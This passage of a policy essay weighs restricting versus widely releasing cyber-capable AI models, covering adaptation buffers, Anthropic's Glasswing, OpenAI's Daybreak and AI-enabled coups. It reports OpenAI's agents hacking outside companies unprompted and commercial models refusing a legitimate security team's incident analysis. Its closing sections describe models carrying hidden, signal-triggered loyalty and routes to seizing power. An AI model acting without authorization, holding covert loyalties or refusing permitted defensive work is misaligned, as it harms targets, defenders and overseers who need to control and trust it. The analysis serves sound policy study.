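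Most of the signatories would profit from what they ask for. Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs the models, and Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent out computers to run them on. Startups that build products on AI want to avoid paying frontier-model prices for every task. Even the extra computing power requested for researchers would raise demand for chips. Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) raises the question of whether the companies are sincere. Self-interest explains OpenAI's and Google's signatures less easily, because a ban on Chinese open-weight models would protect their closed models from competition, although both also release open-weight models. As with Anthropic's support for testing, these interests do not refute the argument, but they are a reason to ask for evidence that wide release helps defenders in practice.

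### What security practitioners argue

People who defend computer networks make a more detailed case. Saxe argues that defenders outnumber attackers and control the software under attack, so they can search a program for flaws before they release it, when no attacker can reach it. They also own more of the specialized chips that run AI, and they have more to gain. A skilled team of attackers with enough resources can already break into any organization it wants, so AI adds relatively little to what it can do. Defenders who are losing have a strong reason to adopt AI quickly.

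Saxe also thinks that capable attackers will avoid closed models, because the companies that run them monitor users and block abuse. Attackers can adapt an open-weight model instead, so restricting closed models would mainly hinder defenders. He wants companies to offer frontier cyber capability widely in closed models, with monitoring and a rapid response to abuse. He also favors stronger American open-weight models, because he sees a danger in Chinese-controlled models executing commands on the servers of democratic countries. He accepts that releasing such models would also help attackers whom nobody can monitor, but considers this the smaller risk.

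Testing software before release does help defenders, but it does nothing for software already in use. The advantage of numbers depends on sharing. When one team fixes a widely used program, everyone who installs the fix benefits, but each hospital still has to defend its own network, and an attacker needs only one way in. The claim about monitored models probably applies more to skilled attackers than to careless or inexperienced ones, who may gain most from AI. Saxe himself cites reports by Anthropic and OpenAI on how attackers use AI, which the companies can see because some attackers do use monitored services. He wrote on July 1, 2026, that attackers' use of AI had caused no crisis so far. Later that month, OpenAI's agents hacked outside companies, although no criminal had directed them.

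In Help Net Security's June 2026 interview *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?*, Jaya Baloo begins with the best argument for restriction. Baloo is chief operating officer and chief information security officer at Aisle, which sells AI tools for finding and fixing software flaws, so she too has a commercial interest. She grants that a capable model lets a novice do things that would otherwise take years of expertise. Access controls would not stop the most determined governments, but they could slow the spread of attack techniques and raise their cost.

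She objects that defenders need the same skills as attackers. A security team can't decide which flaw to fix first without understanding how somebody would exploit each one. Defenders are also short of time, people and tools, while attackers rarely have to wait for budget or purchasing approval. She therefore wants policymakers to ask whether the total benefit to defense outweighs the advantage to offense. The US government has used a similar test, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, to decide whether to disclose a software flaw it has found or keep it for its own use.

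Baloo compares restrictions on AI with the 1990s export controls on cryptography, which she says mainly delayed defenders. The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor describe that history in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026). The US government feared encryption would let criminals communicate out of its reach, so it restricted exports, proposed back doors for investigators and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Court rulings and executive action later rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and commerce.

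This history is good evidence that software can spread despite controls and that those controls can burden law-abiding users most. It is weaker evidence that wide access to AI is safe. Encryption mostly protects the person who uses it, and criminals benefit by hiding their activity, whereas a model that finds software flaws and writes working attacks can directly harm other people. Showing that wide release is safe would also require evidence that defenders fix those flaws before attackers exploit them. Baloo expects defenders to gain more in the end but thinks attackers currently have the momentum.

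### Resilience over nonproliferation

The practitioners worry mainly that restriction deprives defenders of useful tools. Narayanan and Kapoor add in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that safeguards inside a model are a poor way to stop misuse, because whether a request is harmful often depends on facts the model lacks. A criminal preparing to deceive an employee may make two ordinary requests, first for a summary of her public profile and then for a persuasive email. The model cannot tell whether the email is for fraud or marketing. The safeguard therefore stops few criminals unless the developer blocks all such requests, which would deprive many honest users of a useful tool.

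They conclude that the main defenses must be downstream of the model, where attacks reach their targets. These include filters, browser warnings and staff training to counter fraudulent email and, for biological attacks, checks on people who order dangerous materials. The argument works well for fraud but less well for requests with few innocent uses, such as detailed instructions for making a pathogen more lethal, because most people lose nothing if the model refuses them.

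Narayanan and Kapoor argue against nonproliferation because it depends on a single chokepoint. The methods for building AI are well known, with no equivalent of the scarce material in nuclear weapons, and they expect rival states to match frontier models within months. A government that wanted to keep the capability scarce would have to restrict open-weight models, then paid access to closed ones, and perhaps the publication of research. If a breakthrough then made training much cheaper, the controls would fail and society would have few other defenses. Advanced chips are a partial counterexample because they are also a physical bottleneck. Narayanan and Kapoor consider export controls on chips a modest measure but don't think these controls keep dangerous capabilities from becoming widely available.

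Advocates of building defenses do not oppose every restriction, and they accept that testing before release, if done well, could give defenders time to prepare. But they argue that if restriction provides only a few months, investment in resilience is urgent. The short delay is also a problem for their own side, because schools and power companies cannot rebuild their systems in a few months. It therefore makes sense to start early, whether or not a government also restricts access.

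Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is the fuzzer, a program that feeds huge numbers of unusual inputs to other software to make it fail. Fuzzers have long found flaws on a scale no person could match, and anyone can download them. Defenders still made them a standard tool, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that earlier transitions in computer security were painful, and that teenagers could once take down major websites. AI may also go further than a fuzzer. After a fuzzer makes a program fail, somebody still has to turn that failure into an attack, whereas the models AISI tested carried an intrusion through an entire simulated network.

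Much of the case for building defenses in *AI as Normal Technology* rests on the judgment that catastrophic misalignment is the most speculative of the risks. The paper therefore gives more weight to misuse and the concentration of power. It acknowledges that nonproliferation might help contain an uncontrollable superintelligence, and that promoting open-source AI could help unleash one. A reader who thinks catastrophic misalignment is likely could accept everything the paper says about fraudulent email and still favor restriction.

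Spreading AI capability requires funding for models outside the leading companies. In his July 2026 essay *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski proposes a research commons, funded by governments, philanthropists and companies, in which scientists from many institutions would share frontier-scale computing power and access to state-of-the-art models. Konwinski agrees that AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, and he rejects "openness at all costs". But he argues that letting more researchers study the most capable systems would make AI safer, because people correct errors when they can openly challenge one another's assumptions, as they did in medicine and aviation.

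Such a commons could widen access without giving it to everyone, because its members could study a dangerous model together without publishing the weights. It would need rules for what to withhold, which Konwinski does not set out. He accepts that its budget would be smaller than those of the largest companies, and hopes that scarcity would push researchers toward methods the companies overlook. He co-founded Databricks and Perplexity, which both signed the July letter and build products on AI models.

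### Investing in defense and spreading capability

These writers often argue that society should invest more in defenses and that powerful AI should be available to many people, without separating the two claims. The claims support each other in cybersecurity, where the tool that finds a flaw for an attacker also finds it for the owner. The connection is much weaker elsewhere. Air filters, food reserves and backups of hospital records all reduce the damage from attacks, and none of them requires public access to a frontier model.

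One can therefore favor defense and still want to keep capability in few hands. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, supports rapid development of defensive capabilities but also argues that the United States and its allies should keep control over the direction of AI. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues for resilience as part of a strategy for national competition. A government could even restrict a model and use the time it gains to make repairs.

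Others favor spreading capability for reasons that have little to do with defense. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the greater danger at present is the harm that restricting open models would do to innovation and liberty. Someone who cares most about competition or free inquiry could support open weights even if releasing them helped attackers somewhat more than defenders. Buterin criticizes people who want decentralized AI but neglect defense. He thinks their approach may avoid a dictatorship in the short run, but would leave a world where attack is easy and somebody can still take power by offering protection.

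People can also oppose concentration without supporting open weights. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* recommends faster work on resilience and warns against regulation that would concentrate power in a few companies. Evidence that an AI tool helps defenders therefore supports giving it to them, but the separate decision to release its weights also depends on who else would use it.

### Turning access into defense

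Access to a model protects people only after someone uses the model to find a flaw, then writes and installs a fix. Saxe's list of common weaknesses includes missing multi-factor authentication, outdated software with known flaws, and administrator pages exposed to the internet. Organizations could have fixed most of these years ago without AI. Many did not, because they lacked staff, money or time, or thought other work was more urgent.

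Finding more flaws can make the shortage worse. Baloo says that AI-generated reports of flaws have overwhelmed the volunteers who maintain open-source software. The maintainer of curl, a data-transfer program that much other software uses, announced a month's break from reviewing them. Baloo thinks that large companies can make up for restricted access by hiring people, while small ones depend more on AI. That is a reason to give small organizations access, but they are also the least able to act on what a model finds.

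A simple example shows how much adoption matters. Suppose attacks succeed 10% of the time, and a company then releases a tool that both sides can use. Attacks now succeed 20% of the time against organizations that don't use the tool for defense and 2% of the time against those that do. If attackers choose targets at random, then

average success rate = 20% − 18% × share of organizations using the tool for defense

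With 30% of organizations using it, the average attack success rate is 14.6%, up from 10% before the release. More than 56% would have to use it before the release reduced successful attacks. But if attackers already had an equally good open-weight model, the success rate without the release would be 20%, and 14.6% would be an improvement. Faster adoption helps in both cases. Supporters and opponents of wide access can therefore agree about how slowly hospitals adopt new tools and still disagree about a release, because they disagree about what attackers already have.

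The better versions of the defensive argument include a way to pay for that adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor want AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses, and they want rewards for experts who report flaws to cover more than tech companies' products. Saxe would direct defenders' AI toward the old weaknesses on his list. Buterin would use liability to make owners secure their equipment. He also wants new ways to fund public goods, because products that nobody controls are hard to sell at a profit. He acknowledges that the leading projects in most of the fields he cares about, including vaccines, are still proprietary.

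## The case for giving defenders a temporary head start

A company that has built a dangerous model can give it to defenders first and let everyone else have something comparable later. Like advocates of restriction, supporters of this policy think a delay is valuable, but they agree with critics of restriction that it will be short. They want defenders to use the delay to find and fix the flaws that attackers would otherwise exploit. The policy works only if defenders fix enough of these flaws before attackers get an equally capable model.

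### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, set out the argument in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She was responding to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who wanted to keep dangerous AI from terrorists indefinitely by tracking advanced chips, securing model weights and building safeguards into models. Toner also worries that AI could make hugely destructive attacks much easier and that society can't yet reliably prevent them, but she doubts that anyone can keep the capability scarce for more than a couple of years.

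Her reason is that training the best model in the world costs more every year, but once some model has reached a given level of performance, the cost of matching it falls quickly. Export controls on chips can limit who builds a cluster with hundreds of thousands of them, so they may work as a policy on frontier models. But they can't stop someone from putting eight chips in a basement. A policy against terrorism has to restrict a fixed level of ability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid, and more people can afford that level every year.

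Toner imagines that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb keeps shrinking. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch everyone who owned a large plot of land, because soil naturally contains a little uranium. The controls would become more invasive and less effective. Toner therefore looks for an alternative to controls, whereas Bostrom's thought experiment about an easily made nuclear weapon led him to consider universal surveillance.

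She proposes treating the time between a capability's first appearance in a frontier model and its wide availability as an "adaptation buffer", when people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Defenders can use the new model, but much of the preparation she suggests needs no AI, such as training the operators of critical infrastructure, planning for recovery after a major cyberattack, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment. She says she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity and offers these ideas only as a sketch.

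Developers can lengthen the buffer by keeping new models private for a while, which delays its end. Better forecasts and tests can also lengthen it by showing that a capability is coming, so that preparation starts sooner. In 2025, Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices create known pathogens.

She does not promise that any of this will be enough. Several new threats could arrive within a few years, or a new technique could suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking. Her argument covers only misuse, and she is less hopeful that society could adapt to AI systems that escape human control. She suspects that many advocates of nonproliferation really want a delay of a year or two, which is close to her own position.

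*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of diffusion, so success doesn't depend on keeping the capability scarce. It sorts adaptive measures into those that avoid a harmful use, defend against it, or remedy its effects. If criminals use AI to attack hospitals, for example, arresting the gangs makes attacks less likely, repairing software makes them fail, and keeping backups limits the damage.

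Remedies are especially useful when a buffer is short, because they work even if attackers exploit a previously unknown flaw. Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a three-step cycle and say that a society becomes more resilient as it gets better at carrying it out.

### What a buffer can achieve

A head start protects people from a flaw only if defenders find it, fix it and deploy the fix before the buffer ends. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a buffer lasts 4.5 months and that defenders fix half of the remaining flaws every 3 months. Then

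share fixed = 1 − (1/2)^(length of buffer ÷ time to fix half)

The exponent is 1.5, so defenders have fixed about 65% of the flaws when the buffer ends. The table varies the assumptions.

| Illustrative case | Share fixed when the buffer ends |
|---|---|
| 4.5-month buffer, half fixed every 3 months | 65% |
| The same, but defenders wait 1.5 months for access | 50% |
| 9-month buffer, half fixed every 3 months | 88% |
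| 4.5-month buffer, half fixed every 1.5 months | 88% |
| 4.5-month buffer, half fixed every 12 months | 23% |

Doubling the buffer has the same effect here as doubling the speed of repair. But faster repair also helps when the next model arrives, while a longer buffer has to be secured again for each new model.

The protection a 65% repair rate provides depends on the attacker. If a network has ten flaws, any one of which would let an intruder in, and each has a 65% chance of repair, defenders have only about a 1% chance of repairing all ten. An intelligence service that studies this network closely will probably still get in, but a criminal who tries one flaw against thousands of networks will fail much more often than before.

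### Whom withholding delays

The example assumes that attackers wait while defenders work. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) examines that assumption with a mathematical model of three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies, look for a substitute if a company withholds its AI model. Opportunistic attackers use whatever they can get easily. Distributed defenders are the many maintainers and organizations that protect software, often with little money. The company can keep access controlled, give selected defenders a head start before releasing the weights, or release the weights at once with either safeguards or minimal restrictions.

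If the company withholds the model, sophisticated adversaries and defenders each obtain a substitute at a random time. The adversaries do so at a rate λ_S per year and the defenders at a rate λ_D, so their average waits are 1/λ_S and 1/λ_D years. The model then adds up the time each group has the capability, and counts later years for less by applying a discount rate ρ:

discounted years of access = λ ÷ [ρ(λ + ρ)]

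This value rises with λ, so withholding gives sophisticated adversaries more access than defenders exactly when λ_S is greater than λ_D, which is the model's main condition. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which imply average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. With a discount rate of 0.35, adversaries get about 2.1 discounted years of access and defenders about 1.9.

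Adversaries might gain access to restricted AI capabilities faster than defenders. A state agency can steal a model's weights, buy access through an intermediary or use a comparable foreign model, while a small charity may lack the money or the legal right to do any of these. Restrictions can also slow defenders, as they did after the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Commey, the company's security team asked commercial models to analyze the attack, but the models refused because the requests contained real attack commands. The team finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model running on its own computers. This was a single incident, and nobody has measured how often such refusals happen.

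Meeting the condition does not by itself make release the better policy. Release helps a group only if it would otherwise still lack a substitute, and the chance of that after t years is e^(−λt). With Commey's rates, the chance after one year is 39% for sophisticated adversaries and 50% for defenders, so release at that point adds more to the defenders if both find the model equally useful. But opportunistic attackers have almost no other source, so release gives them nearly the full capability. And if defenders instead find substitutes at a rate of 1.5 per year and adversaries at 0.2, release after one year adds about 3.7 times as much to the adversaries as to the defenders.

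To compare the policies, Commey also accounts for the wider benefits of access, the harm from opportunistic misuse and a one-time penalty for weights that nobody can recall. Safeguarded open weights came out best in 43.6% of 2,048 combinations of assumptions, a head start for defenders in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%. These percentages are not the probabilities that each policy is best. Controlled access came out best in 7.7% of combinations when Commey narrowed the ranges of the assumptions and in 32.3% with wider ranges. It did best where opportunistic misuse was severe and sophisticated adversaries were slow to find substitutes.

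The model also gives the probability that a selected defender deploys protection before an adversary finds a substitute and before the public release:

probability = μ ÷ (μ + λ_S) × [1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ)]

Here μ is the rate at which defenders deploy protection and τ is the length of the head start in years. In one of Commey's examples, defenders take two years on average, adversaries take three months, and the head start lasts a year. The probability is then only 11%, and even an unlimited head start could not raise it much. A company can therefore give defenders a year of exclusive access that barely helps them.

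The same formula shows that defenders fix fewer flaws when they can't predict how long a buffer will last. If the 4.5-month buffer in the earlier example were only an average, and could end at any moment, they would fix about 51% of the flaws instead of 65%, because they lose more when the buffer ends early than they gain when it ends late.

The model's main weakness is that it treats each group's search for a substitute as independent. But when a rival company publishes comparable weights, adversaries and defenders can download them on the same day. Differences in speed then come from theft, private purchases and the ability to run a large model. Commey acknowledges that the model excludes shocks that affect both groups at once, such as these releases, and that nobody has measured how long either group takes to find a substitute.

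### How long buffers last

The usual measure is the lag between a leading closed model and an open-weight model that performs about as well. The research organization Epoch AI put it at about four months in 2026. On cyber tasks, AISI found in July 2026 that leading open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. Commey reports that AISI's internal tests between January and September 2025 showed a lag of six to ten months. Evidence about the lag on long, multistep attacks is more limited because it comes from only a few simulated networks.

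Anthropic unveiled Mythos Preview in April 2026, and the Chinese company Z.AI released its open-weight model GLM-5.3 about four months later, in August. Defenders had a head start of about four months only on tasks where GLM-5.3 performs as well as Mythos Preview, and testers have to check this for each task. Anthropic had expected a little more time, predicting in *Expanding Project Glasswing*, published in June 2026, that many other companies would have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months.

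A lag between release dates can overstate or understate the time that defenders have. Defenders may get access weeks after the developer does, which leaves them less time. They may also have more time than the lag, because some attackers may be unable to run a model that they can download. The developer of the open-weight model Kimi K3 published its weights 11 days after announcing it, but recommends at least 64 specialized chips to run it. That keeps out many amateur attackers and small defenders, but not a state.

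Distillation and theft can both shorten the defenders' head start. Distillation, or training on another model's outputs, helps others catch up because it costs less than developing the same ability independently. Gated access makes distillation harder because fewer people see the outputs. If someone steals the model's weights, defenders immediately lose their head start over the thief. The theft may go unnoticed, so defenders could make plans that rely on months of lead time they no longer have.

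As costs fall, more attackers can afford a capability that already exists. AISI estimated that one long run on a simulated network would cost about $85 at advertised prices with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These figures exclude the attacker's labor and are for one attempt, which may fail, but an attacker can afford many failed attempts at about a dollar each.

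### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the largest test so far of whether defenders can use a head start. The company announced it on April 7, 2026, in *Project Glasswing*, and said it did not plan to make its Mythos Preview model generally available. The model had already found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had tested five million times.

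Eleven outside organizations joined at the launch: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model only for defensive work, on their own systems and on open-source software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It also gave $4 million to open-source security organizations.

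The terms caused a dispute over whether participants could share what they learned. Quartz (2026) reported in May that Representative Josh Gottheimer objected to any contract that kept an organization from warning others about urgent cyber risks. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organizations, many of them in power, water and healthcare, from more than 15 countries. Each had to meet Anthropic's security standards before joining.

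According to Anthropic's May update on *Project Glasswing*, about 50 partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in the project's first weeks. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older model.

Anthropic separately scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, which depend mostly on volunteers for repairs. By May 22 the scan had found 23,019 possible flaws, of which the model rated 6,202 as high or critical severity. Anthropic and outside security firms had checked 1,752 of those. About 91% were real, and 62% were both real and serious. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they had no time to design fixes.

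Later counts show the same gap between finding and fixing. They cover different software, so the rows of the table do not form a single series.

| Count | Found | Checked or confirmed | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's open-source scan, May 22 | 23,019 possible flaws | 1,587 real, of 1,752 checked | 97 |
| The same scan, November 2 | 37,966 possible flaws | 5,276 listed publicly after removing duplicates and withdrawals | 217 |
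| Partners' findings (April to July) and Anthropic's (April to October) | About 135,000 | All, by Anthropic's account | More than 9,300 |

The figure of 97 comes from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, and covers flaws of every severity. The November figures come from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). VulnCheck sells information about software flaws, and its researcher Patrick Garrity has followed Anthropic's public ledger of findings since it appeared. The largest count comes from Anthropic itself. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that more than 33,000 of those flaws were of high or critical severity, and that Anthropic thinks the true total is at least five times higher. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* adds that the partner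 figures come from only 33 organizations.

By the largest count, developers have released patches for about 7% of the flaws. The rate is lower in Anthropic's public ledger, where Anthropic had marked about 4% of the roughly 5,100 flaws it had reported to maintainers as fixed. Much of the difference probably comes from who fixes the flaws. The partners include large companies whose paid engineers repair their own code, while open-source maintainers receive reports from strangers and may work unpaid. Anthropic gives the same explanation for why its business customers were fast, fixing over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a less capable model.

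The ledger recorded only 15 more fixes between September 8 and November 2, when more than 2,000 reported flaws were waiting. At that pace, repairing half of them would take over a decade. The ledger almost certainly misses some fixes. In September, Garrity (2026) noted in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 flaws as patched while the ledger showed 202. Anthropic says that maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without a public notice. Even if the true number of fixes were several times higher, most of the reported flaws would remain open.

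Many of the findings were also less serious than they first appeared. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, and the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, had analyzed 34 of the 45 reports Anthropic sent him. He found that 19 described no vulnerability and confirmed six as low in severity. His results come from one carefully maintained program, so they don't establish an error rate for the whole scan.

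Garrity found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws that he could attribute to Anthropic, and he takes this as a sign that the company overstated the danger. It could also mean that defenders fixed the flaws in time, which is the purpose of the program. The security expert Bruce Schneier's criticism in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* is more basic. He says that Anthropic withholds the details and asks people to trust it. Withholding the details of an unfixed flaw protects people who use the affected software, but it also keeps outsiders from checking most of the claims.

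None of these counts measures how many machines run the repaired software. Anthropic reports encouraging signs, such as a Palo Alto Networks release with more than five times the usual number of patches, but a patch protects only the customers who install it.

The program is mainly short of labor, and its original budget was not designed to address that. Anthropic offered 25 times as much in credits, which mostly pay for finding flaws, as it gave to organizations that support open-source maintainers. In June it said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them. In October it said it had reviewed by hand only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws. It also launched OSS Scanner, a free tool that lets maintainers request a scan and check the results themselves. This removes a bottleneck at Anthropic but gives maintainers more work.

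Meanwhile, maintainers are getting less time to fix individual flaws before they become public. Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) reports that from January 2027 Anthropic will publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them to the maintainer, down from 90, with exceptions for software that is hard to update. Anthropic's reason is that another model is increasingly likely to find the same flaw. The ledger supports this, since entries marked as duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670 between September and November. A flaw that one defender has found twice with different tools may also be known to an attacker, so keeping it secret for three months offers less protection than it used to. But the shorter deadline will expose users whose maintainers cannot keep up.

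### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI launched its own program, Daybreak, in May 2026, with three levels of access from the start (The Hacker News, 2026). Anyone could use GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards. Verified defenders could use a version with fewer restrictions on systems they were authorized to test. A more permissive model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was available for simulated attacks. Organizations had to request a scan or contact OpenAI's sales team.

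Anthropic and OpenAI began with different plans for spreading protection. Anthropic first gave its model to the makers of widely used software, so that one repair could protect many users. OpenAI relied more on intermediaries. In June it began letting security companies build its models into their products, and it widened this arrangement in August with *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*. A small business that already pays a security company could then benefit without applying to OpenAI. The August changes included a newer model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse especially risky requests. SiliconANGLE reports that customers can't use it to look for weak points in live systems.

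OpenAI also tackled the shortage of repairs by founding Patch the Planet with the security firm Trail of Bits. The program helps open-source projects fix the flaws that are found. ITPro reports that more than 30 projects joined, including curl and Python. OpenAI has also committed $1 billion in subsidized access over six months for local governments, infrastructure operators, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. This is ten times Anthropic's original credits and goes to organizations that need help more, but the sum is the value of the access and includes no money for staff.

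Daybreak's results are harder to judge than Glasswing's. OpenAI says its engineers found two serious flaws in the Chrome browser, which Google then fixed. But The National CIO Review's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak to Focus on Software Remediation* notes that many findings are still confidential while maintainers work on them, so outsiders have little to review. Anthropic's ledger has embarrassed the company, but Garrity used it to find the gap between discoveries and fixes.

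### Choosing the defenders

A head start requires someone to decide who counts as a defender. Anthropic chose organizations whose failure would hurt the most people, and it estimated that for most of its June partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to use scarce access, but it also let some of the world's largest technology companies use a powerful model first, and they compete with many firms left out.

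In October 2026, Anthropic merged Glasswing into a broader program with three levels. Individual researchers and open-source maintainers can apply for the first, which covers defensive work such as analyzing malicious software. Only organizations can apply for the second, which allows authorized simulated attacks. The third has the fewest restrictions and covers systems such as power grids and flight control. According to CNA, Anthropic vets each member of this level together with the US government. Officials can spot risks that a company would miss, but this means a foreign grid operator needs US approval to test its defenses with the best tools. A government could use that approval for political ends.

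Small organizations benefit somewhat even if they aren't chosen, because they run software that the chosen companies repair. They benefit less when no major organization uses the same software, and not at all if they don't install the updates. Anthropic said in June that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. It had about 200 partners at the time, or at most 0.2% of that number. The October program and OpenAI's subsidies should narrow the gap, but a school with no security staff may have nobody to complete the application.

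Other countries face a similar problem, since all eleven outside launch partners were American. An organization that neither program admits must wait for an open-weight version to get a comparable model, and attackers get that version on the same day. The organization can still use the buffer for backups, training and other measures that need no AI, as Toner suggests, but it has no head start in finding flaws.

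*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) argues that open weights make defenders less dependent on a few providers. The open letter of July 2026 makes the same argument, which the framework applies to organizations in any country. Z.AI, which makes the GLM models, co-wrote the framework and benefits from this argument. Even so, an open-weight model may be the only capable one available to a country outside the gated programs, which gives that country less reason to support any international limit on such models.

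### Whether the head start ends

A company that sells restricted access to a model has reasons to keep the restriction after it stops protecting anyone. Commey lists subscription revenue, usage data and customers' dependence on the provider. The company might therefore withhold the model for longer than is good for society. A company may also release weights too early to establish its model as a standard, while the harm from misuse falls on other people.

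A head start could also become permanent even if no single model stays restricted. Anthropic's October program includes its future models. If each new model goes first to approved users, every capability eventually spreads, but approved users always have something better than everyone else. Some people consider this the best form of protection because defenders could use the newest model against attackers who have only older ones. Toner thinks this can work to some extent in some cases but prefers to treat it as one part of preparation. A permanent lead would also keep capability concentrated in the companies that grant access.

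Anthropic has widened access so far, from about 50 partners in April to 200 in June, and by October a much larger group could apply. Its public models can now help anyone find and fix flaws in their own code, with restrictions on other uses. In June the company said it wanted to make Mythos-class models generally available once it had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse, which no developer had at the time. This is a reasonable condition, but Anthropic decides when it has been met. The company also hopes to give defenders a "permanent advantage", which would be compatible with equal access if it came from better software.

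Commey proposes tying a head start to results such as tested patches, the number of protected systems and support for organizations that could not otherwise deploy a fix. A review would follow if comparable foreign weights became available, costs fell substantially or the promised repairs were not delivered. These conditions would make it harder to keep a restriction out of habit. But Glasswing's list of unrepaired flaws has grown every time Anthropic has updated it, so a company that promised to wait until defenders had finished might never have to open access. A fixed end date would prevent that, though the model might then be released while most of the flaws were still unrepaired.

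## The case that concentrated capability is itself a threat

A company or government that withholds a dangerous model from everyone else can still use it. Some researchers consider this as serious a danger as terrorism or cyberattack, because a small group with sole use of very capable AI might be able to take over a country. The simple formula for expected harm left out this risk of abuse by the holder. The argument depends on what has stopped people from seizing power in the past and whether AI would remove those obstacles.

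### How AI could help a small group seize power

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, who argued against a single Western AGI project, made the best-known version of the case with Lukas Finnveden in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They begin with the fact that anyone who wants to take or hold power needs soldiers to carry out orders, officials to run the state and workers to keep the economy going, and all of them can refuse. In December 2024, for example, South Korea's president declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many soldiers were slow to act, lawmakers got into the building and voted against the decree, and martial law ended within hours.

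AI could do the work of soldiers and civil servants. In *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, an interview with Gultasli, Davidson points out that soldiers must refuse illegal orders and that civil servants can delay an order of doubtful legality, such as one for mass surveillance. A developer could build AI workers to obey every order.

As a rough illustration, suppose a plot needs 100 people, and each independently has a 5% chance of refusing and raising the alarm. The chance that nobody does is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. If AI does the work of 90 of them, the chance that none of the other ten refuses is about 60%. Real soldiers do not decide independently, since many wait to see which side is winning, so the first few refusals matter even more.

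*AI-Enabled Coups* describes three routes to power. One is to build loyalty into AI systems openly. A head of state could order the army's AI systems to obey him personally and present this as the normal chain of command. Once those systems did enough of the army's work, he could use them to carry out orders that soldiers would have refused.

Another route is hidden loyalty. An executive, a rogue employee or a foreign spy could train a model to serve them secretly, and governments would then install it themselves. Testers might miss the loyalty because they can try only a small share of possible situations, and the model might behave normally until it received a particular signal. The model could also pass the loyalty on to its successors if developers used it to build them.

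The remaining route is exclusive access to a decisive capability. The leaders of an AI project might have sole use of systems far better than anyone else's at hacking, weapons design or political strategy because they had not released them. Davidson thinks such a lead could grow quickly and in secret if AI begins to automate AI research. Better algorithms require no new data centers for outsiders to notice, and a company might prefer to use its best systems for its own research rather than sell them. He adds that restricting dangerous models for safety could also leave an enormously powerful technology with perhaps a few hundred or a few thousand people.

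Davidson gives roughly even odds that such a feedback loop will produce extremely rapid progress within five years. This estimate is a personal judgment, and the argument has other uncertain premises. No army can yet replace its soldiers with machines, but a ruler might not need to replace them all if AI surveillance let a small, loyal police force find the organizers of every protest. The plotters would also need AI that reliably does what they want. OpenAI's agents attacked outside companies in July 2026 without anyone ordering it, which suggests that developers cannot yet guarantee obedience. Unreliable AI would make a coup riskier for the plotters, but it could also harm other people.

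### Lasting concentration, with or without a coup

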